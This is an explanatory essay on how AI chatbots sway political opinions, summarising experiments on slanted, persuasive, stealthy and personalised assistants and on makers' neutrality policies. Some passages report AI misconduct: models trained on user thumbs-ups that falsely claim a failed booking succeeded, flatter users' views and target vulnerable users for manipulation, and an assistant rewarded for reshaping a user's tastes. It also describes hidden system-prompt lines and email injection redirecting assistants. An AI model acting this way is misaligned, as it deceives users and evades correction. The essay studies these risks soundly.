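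Conversation gives a slanted assistant more opportunity to influence its user. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants used it to learn about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. About four in five started by asking what the subject was. The conservative model reduced both Democrats' and Republicans' support for two policies that liberals usually favour. The liberal model increased support for those policies no more than the neutral model, which itself moved both groups to the left.

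In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans, and could revise their budgets after talking to the model. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. The three models used much the same rhetorical techniques, but the conservative one stressed citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one stressed fairness and vulnerable residents.

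These were artificial slants on subjects that few people have firm opinions about. A presidential election is a harder test, and Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, used one without adding any slant. They recruited 935 registered voters while Joe Biden and Donald Trump were the presumptive nominees. Most of them discussed the candidates' policies over five exchanges with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4, which had no instruction to persuade. The models already favoured Biden. In a separate test, for example, 18 models refused 35.6% of questions about the negative effects of his policies but only 16.9% of the same questions about Trump's.

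Biden's lead in the sample grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points after the conversations. About a quarter of the neutral voters moved towards him, and nearly a fifth of Trump's supporters became less supportive of Trump. Potter and colleagues can't say why these voters changed their views. Neutral voters moved more when the model's answers leaned further towards Biden, which suggests that the slant contributed, but accurate information about policies could also have changed some minds. Participants stated their preferences straight after the chat, months before they would vote.

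Chatbots can leave people better informed, too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* estimates that 13% of eligible voters used chatbots for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election. In trials, 2,858 people researched immigration, climate change, criminal justice or vaccines with either a chatbot or a search engine. Afterwards they believed more true statements and fewer false ones. The improvement was about the same with the chatbot as with the search engine, even when the chatbot was told to be more persuasive.

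This result is reassuring about false information, but it doesn't rule out a political effect, because the tenant who saw only the five favourable studies of rent caps read nothing false either.

### Chatbots that argue openly

In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that openly took a side. They randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. More than 2,300 Americans took part. They exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot, which was told to be respectful and stick to facts, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

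The conversations changed people's preferences by more than traditional video adverts typically do. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third of the shift remained weeks later. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia, so secrecy can't explain the effect.

David Rand, a senior author of the paper, attributes the chatbots' persuasiveness to the number of factual claims they made. He points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that these claims weren't always accurate, and that an argument can mislead by omission even when every claim in it is true.

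*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding comparison of AI with human persuaders. In three of its four experiments, people in the UK rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and canvassers who had typically had about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The researchers offered the best performers prizes of up to £1,000.

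| Human persuader | Points gained, compared with a chat about something else | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| The best tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap, though the debaters' improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote about 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

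Across all the human and AI conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at spotting false claims, as the share of inaccurate claims had almost no relationship with whether they felt their partner had made things up. If her landlord used such a system to argue against the cap, the tenant might be impressed by 37 claims but able to check only two or three.

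AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting participants to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation.

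### Eight weeks with a hidden aim

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure that people discussed the chosen subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) let users decide whether to discuss it. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other features of a commercial product, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After people had used the chatbot for four weeks to get familiar with it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

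- The stealth group, with 1,422 people, used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions.
- The control group, with 1,106 people, used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- The single-conversation group, with 632 people, also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

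For people who began with no view, the researchers picked the side at random. They chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it fits into conversations about jobs, money and automation. Under its secret instructions, the chatbot could mention basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted. The researchers paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any topic.

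After eight weeks, the stealth group had moved 0.034 standard deviations towards the chatbot's side, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved people 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. Velez and colleagues also treated one question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot measure. The open conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points, while the stealth chatbot shifted it by 1 point, with a margin of error that includes zero. There was no sign in the weekly surveys that the effect built up, which is evidence against small nudges compounding, at least over two months.

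### Why the hidden arguments did so little

The chatbot seldom mentioned basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen it do so. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the figure to 60% by the end. Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. It would have had fewer chances to bring up other political subjects, since immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations on the platform and abortion in 0.04%.

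But the rarity of these arguments explains only part of the gap. Being in the stealth group raised a person's chance of seeing at least one argument for the chatbot's side by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from the people who saw one, Velez and colleagues estimate that their average shift would be 0.068, about twice the 0.034 for the whole group. That is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats suggested that they would give the chatbot more openings saw more arguments but weren't any more persuaded.

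The arguments were also short and easy to ignore. In a typical stealth conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. Someone in the stealth group had an average of about 2.2 such conversations, so she saw roughly 120 words in eight weeks. That is more than half as many as in the open conversation, but the effect was only about a tenth as large. The most likely reason is that people in the stealth group gave the arguments less attention. A tenant who asks for help with a budget wants to know whether she can afford her rent, and may skim a sentence about basic income.

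Timing probably widened the gap further. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation minutes after it ended, while a stealth participant might have last seen an argument weeks earlier. Among stealth participants who had an opening for an argument in the day before the final survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations. This comparison isn't randomised, because people's behaviour determined who had a recent opening, but it fits the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

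A smaller test in the same project gives a rough idea of how much timing matters. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to be either positive or balanced. The positive version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 of that remained three weeks later. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.22, which is still more than six times the stealth effect.

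This smaller test also shows that a hidden slant can work when people are thinking about the subject. In the autocomplete experiments, too, suggestions that most people considered balanced moved opinions on standardised testing by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, about as much as the open conversation about basic income did. The subjects and measures differ, so the match may be a coincidence. But the people writing those essays had to keep thinking about testing until they finished, and a user's engagement with the subject seems to matter more than whether the assistant admits to having a side.

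### What the eight weeks leave open

The experiment covered one policy, and Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on more divisive issues, where people's opinions are firmer. But a company could push harder than they did. They told the chatbot to be discreet and changed only its system prompt, whereas post-training can make a model more persuasive. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. Eight weeks is short compared with the years someone may spend with one assistant. The researchers cancelled a planned second survey because the first effect was so small, so the experiment can't show how long either effect lasts.

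The stealth chatbot also had to work a single hidden aim into conversations about other things. A slant from pretraining or post-training can affect answers on many subjects, including those the user raises. If the tenant asks about rent caps the week before a vote, a slanted assistant doesn't need to change the subject, and she will probably read the answer carefully. Her situation would be closer to the experiments by Fisher or Potter and their colleagues. Anthropic estimates that politics and social issues come up in nearly 6% of US conversations with Claude. This suggests that such conversations are uncommon, but more common than chances to bring up basic income were.

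Small effects could still decide a close vote. If 50,000 voters in the tenant's city used the same assistant and it moved their support for the cap by one percentage point, that would shift 500 votes. The estimate is too uncertain to conclude that this would happen.

A company that tried it would also risk losing customers. People in the stealth group were slightly more likely than the control group to say the chatbot seemed biased and was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it after the study, though they had used it just as much during the eight weeks. More forceful arguments would probably have changed more minds, but people rated the openly persuasive chatbot as far more biased.

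### Whether warnings help

The autocomplete researchers expected people to resist the suggestions if they knew about the slant. In their second experiment, they warned some participants before the writing task and told others straight afterwards. Neither changed how far opinions moved. Fisher and colleagues gave no warnings, but about half of the people with a slanted model recognised the slant. It influenced them about as much as those who didn't recognise it, though the sample was too small to rule out that recognising the slant gave some protection.

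Warnings have worked better against chatbots that argue. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and the model usually argued against their view. Some first read a short warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may emphasise one side of an issue. Without a warning, people's views moved by about 8 points out of 100. Warnings cut that shift by 48%. Telling people which side the model would take, in addition to the warning, gave no significant extra protection. The warnings didn't significantly reduce people's general trust in AI.

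The difference may be that someone in a debate can look for weak points and argue back, while someone using autocomplete has no opponent to answer. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some of their 2,144 participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The strongest version of the warning added a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the other side. The warning made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive, and in the transcripts, warned participants wrote more and argued more. If the act of writing is what changes people's minds, a warning may not protect a tenant who still has to finish her letter with suggestions appearing as she types. Williams-Ceci's team wonders whether a warning would work better beside each suggestion.

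No experiment has compared the same warning in both settings, so the difference could also come from the wording, the topics or the models. A warning that makes people resist a chatbot can also stop it from correcting their mistakes. DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed ChatGPT to be truthful and to correct beliefs that most academic economists reject, including some about the benefits of rent control. Of the people who got no message about bias, 34% completely abandoned their initial belief, compared with 22% of those who got the strongest message.

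## Whether knowing the user makes manipulation easier

After a year of daily use, an assistant might know that the tenant is afraid of eviction, makes hasty decisions late at night and trusts her sister more than any newspaper. It could then choose the argument most likely to persuade her, for the benefit of whoever controls it, whether that is its maker, an advertiser, a political campaign or her landlord. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, wants companies to fit models to individuals but still counts psychological manipulation among the genuine dangers.

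In experiments so far, personal details have made chatbots only slightly more persuasive. But those chatbots had only a few survey answers about each person, far less than an assistant could learn from a year of messages, and most of the tests lasted minutes. An assistant could also influence users more slowly, by changing what they want until they are easier to please.

### What personal details add to an argument

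A chatbot can persuade people without knowing anything about them, so a fair test compares tailored arguments with generic ones. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, is the biggest such test, with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which a model argued for it. When the models had no personal details, opinions moved 8.5 points more than in a control group. Giving the models personal details added 0.43 points, about 5% of that effect.

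The researchers tried three ways of using the details. The simplest was to put the person's starting opinion and her explanation of it in the prompt. Another was to fine-tune models on conversations that included this information and facts such as age and party. The most elaborate used a reward model to choose, from at least 12 possible replies, the one predicted to persuade that particular person most. No method added more than one point in any experiment.

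Other changes mattered much more. Post-training for persuasion raised the effect by as much as 51%, and a better prompt raised it by as much as 27%. Among the prompts, telling models to use facts and evidence worked best. Telling them to reframe the issue in moral terms worked less well than just telling them to be as persuasive as possible.

The effect of prompting depends on the model, though. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested the same facts-and-evidence prompt on four newer models. The prompt reduced GPT-4.1's effect on people's support for a policy from 17 percentage points to 13, but made the Claude, Gemini and Grok models slightly more persuasive.

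Tailoring helps only if different arguments work on different people. Suppose an argument about fairness moves half of all voters by 9 points and the rest by 8, while an argument about cost does the reverse. Using either argument on everyone moves opinion by 8.5 points on average. Perfect tailoring would give each voter the argument that moves them by 9, a gain of only half a point. Hackenburg and colleagues think their results fit a case like this, where people's responses don't differ much.

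The generic chatbots may also have tailored their replies, since conversations averaged seven turns and a chatbot could respond to whatever the person said. For example, a tenant who mentions her rent rise in her first message has already told the chatbot the most useful fact about herself.

### Why some studies found larger gains

The best-known evidence for tailoring is weaker than it first seemed. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 online for ten minutes. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than when the opponent was a human without them. Human opponents who had the facts did no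 better than those who didn't.

The 81% compares a tailored AI with a human, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 had without tailoring. The original paper also reported that GPT-4 with the facts significantly outperformed GPT-4 without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in a September *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. They now estimate that the facts raised the odds by 49%, with a margin of error from a 3% reduction to a 128% increase. The experiment was too small to tell whether tailoring helped GPT-4 a lot or not at all.

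In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages tailored to psychological traits. These included iPhone adverts for extraverts and introverts, and speeches on climate change that appealed to either loyalty or fairness. People tended to prefer messages that matched their personality or values, and 20 of the 33 effects tested were statistically significant. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found that people also rated real political adverts from Facebook as more persuasive when the text suited their personality.

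But most of these tests compared matching messages with messages written for somebody else. An introvert may rate the quiet advert higher because the party-loving one puts her off, in which case a generic advert might have done just as well. Only the last study by Matz and colleagues included generic adverts. Participants who first saw a tailored advert for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than those who first saw a generic one. There was no reliable difference for Nike trainers.

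Tailoring may suit holidays better than policies. An advert for Rome can mention museums to one reader and nightlife to another, and each learns something that helps her judge whether she would enjoy the trip. But a rent cap has the same effect on new building whether or not the reader is an extravert. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a review of 57 studies in which tailored health leaflets were better at changing behaviour. That also makes sense, since health advice such as how to give up smoking is only useful to the people it applies to.

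The studies also measured different things. People can rate an advert as persuasive without changing their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's style changed how much people trusted it but didn't consistently change how much they gave to charity. Matz and colleagues found a similar gap when each participant read one climate speech. People rated a speech matched to them as more effective, but they weren't reliably willing to donate more to the politician.

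*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, a 2024 experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, found no advantage when GPT-4 tailored political messages to people's demographics. Teeny and Matz, two of the researchers on the Matz study, objected that simple demographics were too crude and that GPT-4 had barely tailored the messages. In their 2024 *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that there had been little tailoring, but answered that demographics are what political campaigns actually have and that their own experiment had measured changes in attitude. They also said that richer data might well produce an effect.

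The remaining null result does not rule out a small gain from personalisation. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), by Argyle, Busby and colleagues, about 3,700 Americans took part in experiments on immigration and on teachers' politics in the classroom. GPT-4 changed their attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but messages tailored to their traits and beliefs were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. The experiments could reliably detect differences of two points or more, so they could easily have missed a difference of half a point.

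Together, the political experiments suggest that knowing the user makes a model slightly more persuasive. A company that wanted to sway votes would gain more from a better-trained model than from the personal data used in these experiments.

### What a longer record might reveal

None of these experiments used a model trained on years of someone's writing. In the Salvi study, GPT-4 received six facts about each participant, and in the final Matz study, ChatGPT received a single personality trait. Even in the *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the models received only a rating, a short explanation and nine facts. A persuader with access to the tenant's emails would have details of her debts, her quarrels and the date her lease ends.

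More data about a person doesn't always improve predictions about them. The digital twins built from 500 survey answers captured little of how each person's opinions differed from other people's, so they would probably be poor at predicting which argument for a rent cap would persuade one tenant but not her neighbour. The *Science* study used a reward model to attempt such predictions directly, and the gain was less than a point.

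A long record could be more useful for choosing when to make an argument. It might show that the tenant received a rent demand this morning and has been asking about homelessness since. An unscrupulous campaign could message her tonight with the same argument it uses on everyone. The experiments didn't test this, because they assigned each person a topic and started the conversation whenever the person turned up. Ethics boards are unlikely to approve a study that waits for participants to have a crisis.

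### When the assistant changes what its user wants

An assistant could also influence the tenant without anyone deciding to persuade her. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes an incentive to change people from an intention to do so. A system has such an incentive if changing people increases its reward in training.

Suppose an assistant sends the tenant a weekly briefing on housing news. She rates each briefing out of 10, and the assistant is trained to maximise her total rating over ten weeks. She always gives balanced briefings a 6. She dislikes angry, one-sided briefings at first, but each one makes her a little angrier, so she likes the next one better.

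| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| Angry | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 69 |

The angry briefings earn few points at first, but their total catches up in week 7 and ends nine points ahead. The briefings are no better in week 10 than in week 1, and the assistant earns the extra points by changing the tenant's tastes.

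Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a mathematical form. In a simplified version of their notation, the assistant maximises

r(θ₁, a₁) + r(θ₂, a₂) + … + r(θ₁₀, a₁₀)

where aₜ is the briefing in week t, θₜ stands for the tenant's tastes in that week, and r is her rating. This week's briefing affects this week's rating, but it also affects next week's θ. If the assistant looks far enough ahead, it can pay to accept a few bad ratings in exchange for a reader who is easier to please. In Carroll and colleagues' own example, a system shows conspiracy theories to a man who doesn't want them. The first one costs 100 points, but it turns him into a believer, and every later one earns 100.

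One possible remedy is to score every briefing by the tenant's initial tastes, replacing each θ in the sum with θ₁. The angry briefings would then score 3 every week, for a total of 30, and the balanced ones would score much higher. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) proposes this for systems that choose posts on social media. Such a system would be rewarded for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so changing those opinions would not increase its reward.

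The remedy also has a drawback, because the assistant keeps serving the preferences people had at the start even after those preferences change. If the tenant was already angry when she signed up, the assistant would keep feeding her anger after she had grown tired of it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that learns a client's preferences at the start, when he approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought, and goes on encouraging those habits.

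They compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and found flaws in all of them. Some rewarded unwanted influence, and others were so cautious that the system would often do nothing. The problem is hard partly because the calculation doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. Few people would object if the rising scores described a teacher introducing a pupil to difficult poetry.

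Today's training gives models little reason to plan ten weeks ahead. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and well-being, this training relies on ratings from single sessions, which reward agreement and reassurance at the expense of a user's longer-term interests. A personal model that keeps learning from its user, like Gwern's guardian angel, could be more exposed to the long-term problem, because it would learn from the user's choices while also helping to shape them.

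### What models learn from thumbs-ups

An older experiment shows how badly training on user feedback can go wrong. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They repeatedly had the model hold conversations, then trained it to make the well-rated answers more likely.

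Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a flight booking failed, the model learned to tell the user it had succeeded, or to suggest the trip was a bad idea anyway. On political questions, it inferred the user's opinion from the wording of the question and learned to agree strongly, however extreme the view.

In the therapy conversations, the researchers described only some of the simulated users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when these vulnerable users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to identify them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

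Here the model used the personal information to identify whom to manipulate, which the political experiments weren't designed to test. They reported averages, which can hide a large effect on a few people. If tailoring gained 20 points with 2% of users and nothing with the rest, the average would rise by only 0.4 points, about what Hackenburg and colleagues found. Nothing in their results suggests that this happened, but a small average gain doesn't rule it out.

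The obvious safeguards worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety training improved the model's scores on safety tests more than its behaviour. When another language model was used to filter out bad conversations, the model sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation. On standard tests of sycophancy, the manipulative models often scored no worse than before.

All of this happened with an old, small model and simulated users that the researchers had designed to reward bad behaviour. Evidence from real users is milder. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of "disempowerment" in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, by which they mean that a conversation could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't their own, or acting against their values. Severe cases of the most common kind, false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in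 a thousand conversations.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. Approval was much lower when the conversation showed that users had already acted against their values, often with regret. But it was still above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know the belief was false. Training directly on these ratings would therefore reward some of the answers that misled people.

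Sharma and colleagues also used 360 invented conversations to test whether a standard Anthropic reward model favours disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not substantially change the share that were disempowering. This suggests that ordinary training may not teach a model to manipulate people, but training with this reward model wouldn't reliably stop a model from doing so either.

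### Five days with a personalised chatbot

The Google DeepMind trial of relationship advice is a rare test of how personalisation affects real people over more than one session. Akbulut and colleagues compared groups whose chatbots had survey profiles or memory summaries with a control group whose chatbot had no personal information.

Most of the changes over the five days occurred in all three groups. People rated the chatbot as more competent, described their conversations as more intimate and said they were more willing to take its advice. By the end, they also found it more acceptable to tell a chatbot intimate things. Every group used a chatbot, so some of the change could come from answering the same questions every day. But it can't come from personalisation, because the chatbot with no personal information had the same effect.

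Personalisation didn't make users more obedient. After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing to take the chatbot's advice than the non-personalised group. The chatbot with memory had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalise may have been the cause. In a later exercise, the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. The personalised groups accepted no more of the impossible ideas than the non-personalised group did, but the memory group accepted somewhat more of the plausible ones.

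The finding most relevant to manipulation is that, over the five days, the number of personal details people revealed rose about 60% faster in the memory group than in the group without personalisation. People in the memory group didn't describe their conversations as any more intimate, so they may not have noticed that they were revealing more. The difference in average disclosure over the whole trial narrowly missed statistical significance. If the pattern is real, memory helps an assistant collect the personal information a manipulator would need.

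After five days, participants who used the memory chatbot or the ordinary one were less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice, but those whose chatbot used a survey profile were not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations seems more like a friend and so replaces one more easily.

The chatbots in this trial had no hidden aim, had instructions not to guess at anything participants hadn't told them, and never discussed politics. The trial therefore shows what personalisation does when nobody is trying to exploit it.

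### Advertising and access to the data

Advertising gives companies a reason to use what they know about users to sway them. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026 and said the adverts would not influence the chatbot's answers. Users can see an advert and discount it, but a recommendation inside an answer is harder to recognise as advertising. The Rome experiment suggests that tailoring may be more useful for selling holidays than for changing political opinions, so a company could profit from personal data even if the same data were nearly useless to a political campaign.

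Labelling tailored messages may not help much. Matz and colleagues told some participants that AI had written the iPhone adverts to suit different personalities, and this made no detectable difference to their preference for adverts that matched their own. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings on political adverts tailored to personality, and the tailored adverts kept their advantage. Warnings worked better against chatbots that argued openly.

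The data can also harm the tenant without being used to persuade her. If her landlord learned from a leaked chat history that she was organising her neighbours, he might decide not to renew her lease. European data protection law puts political opinions in the same specially protected category as health and religion. But her letter supporting the rent cap reveals her opinions even if the assistant has no field marked "politics".

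Several people besides the tenant might be able to read the data her assistant stores. Staff at the company may have access, a court can demand records, and a thief with her password would see whatever she sees. Storing the data on her own computer would stop the company from reading it, but wouldn't stop someone who steals the computer.

Redirecting the assistant can be even easier than reading its data. Someone could use one line in a system prompt to make an assistant that knows the tenant well argue against the cap, and the Grok incidents show that a single employee may be able to add such a line. A hidden instruction in an email might redirect one user's assistant in the same way. If the tenant's assistant used an adapter, someone who copied the adapter could test messages on an imitation of her before sending her one. Today's imitations are probably too inaccurate for this to work well,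 but she would have no way of knowing when they had become good enough.

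## Who should set a chatbot's politics

Hidden instructions to sway the tenant would be wrong whoever wrote them, but somebody still has to write an assistant's ordinary instructions. The maker currently writes most of them, usually with a default that it considers neutral. Other proposals would let each user, a representative group of people, competing partisan companies or the government decide. Most of these arrangements would produce much the same letter for our tenant because she has said which side she is on, but the results would differ more if she hadn't.

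### A neutral default

The main argument for neutrality is that one assistant serves people who disagree. A landlord and a tenant can both rely on an assistant that takes neither side. People also seem to want neutrality, since both Democrats and Republicans preferred neutral answers in the ratings that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall collected.

Full political neutrality is impossible, according to a 2025 Stanford HAI study summarised by Brookings. Training text contains political leanings, users add their own through their questions, and a moderate position is also a political one. Even a careful answer about a rent cap must use some name for the policy and list one effect before another. If it gives equal space to a tenants' union and a landlords' association, it leaves out people who want the city to own the flats.

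Stanford researchers suggest that an assistant can approximate neutrality by refusing political questions, presenting all reasonable viewpoints or labelling an answer as non-neutral. Refusing is the simplest option, but it leaves the user without help and is easy to get around. In Brookings' tests, nearly all the chatbots that at first declined a quiz question answered it after one or two more requests. Presenting all reasonable viewpoints requires somebody to decide which ones are reasonable, and a label only works if the maker has noticed the answer's slant.

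An assistant can also be wrong to stay neutral. In *AI's Political Architecture*, the political scientist Andrew Hall recalls that in February 2024 someone asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more. Gemini replied that it was up to each person to decide. Hall proposes that models stay neutral only when a question depends on values or the evidence is mixed, and state the facts plainly when the evidence is overwhelming.

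Rent control raises both kinds of question, so a model would have to tell them apart. Hall admits that deciding when evidence is settled is enormously difficult, and wants companies to publish how their models decide this.

Language models may also make users' own writing more neutral. Gârbacea cites research in which prolonged use of the models was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. If most of the letters a council receives are neutral, it learns little about what its residents want.

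### What the makers say their models should do

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. It announced the latest version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, the model should approach questions objectively by default but can take a side when asked. 林 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* that the model shouldn't adopt a viewpoint just because it has guessed what the user would prefer.

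The new version of the Model Spec also explains how the model should use past conversations and memories to understand what a user wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Together, these rules seem to allow ChatGPT to use the tenant's city when she asks about rents, but not to give her only the arguments for the rent cap because it remembers that she rents.

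OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains the company's reluctance to let models judge what is good for society. If models obeyed or ignored instructions on that basis, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI similarly warns against a model that "privately decides" what an individual user really wants, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The model may suggest to a tenant that she could regret sending an angry letter, but she decides whether to send it.

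OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Mowshowitz adds that many of the Spec's new examples have answers so obvious that they don't show what the model should do in a hard case. Developers and users can change most of the defaults, but OpenAI keeps the most important power, which is to set the limits on those changes.

Anthropic trains its models on a document called *Claude's Constitution*. The company describes it as the final authority on its vision for Claude, but warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. On politics, Anthropic compares Claude's role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. By default, it wants Claude to give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and generally not volunteer opinions on the most divisive issues. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if the answer is unwelcome.

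Hall notes that Musk has promised to make Grok "politically neutral". A system prompt that xAI published in 2025 allowed Grok to ignore a user's restrictions if a political question was designed to force a partisan answer, and to look for a non-partisan view instead. OpenAI's policy gives the user more say, since its model can take a side on request. A system prompt is a weaker commitment than a policy document because the company can rewrite it quickly.

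All three companies therefore say they want something close to neutrality, but their models scored very differently in the Washington Post's test. The tenant can learn little from a company's stated aim about the answer she will get.

### The user's own choice

Gârbacea argues that no shared default can serve everyone. A maker typically combines ratings from a few thousand people and then serves billions of users. The resulting chatbot suits an average user who may not exist, a problem Gârbacea calls "preference mediocrity".

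Gârbacea also argues that no way of combining preferences is free of value judgements, and takes this idea from the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. The difficulty shows up with three raters and the three versions of the tenant's letter:

| Rater | Favourite | Second | Last |
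|---|---|---|---|
| A | Advocate's | Two-sided | Softened |
| B | Two-sided | Softened | Advocate's |
| C | Softened | Advocate's | Two-sided |

Raters A and C prefer the advocate's letter to the two-sided one. A and B prefer the two-sided letter to the softened one. But B and C prefer the softened letter to the advocate's, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whichever letter the maker chooses, two of the three raters prefer the same alternative.

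Makers usually average scores rather than count votes between letters, so Arrow's theorem doesn't apply directly, as Gârbacea acknowledges. Averaging can always produce a winner, but the winner depends on how the maker compares one person's strong preference with another's weak one.

One objection to personal models is that nobody could audit billions of assistants that all behave differently. Gârbacea replies that companies can personalise within limits. They can freely adapt style, tone and level of detail, but politics and other value-laden subjects need safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has learned about them. Factual accuracy must not vary with the user's preferences.

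Gârbacea argues less convincingly, in reply to the fear of manipulation, that imposing the majority's preferences on everybody is also a form of manipulation. This stretches the word, because a standard answer may suit the tenant badly without deceiving her or exploiting information about her.

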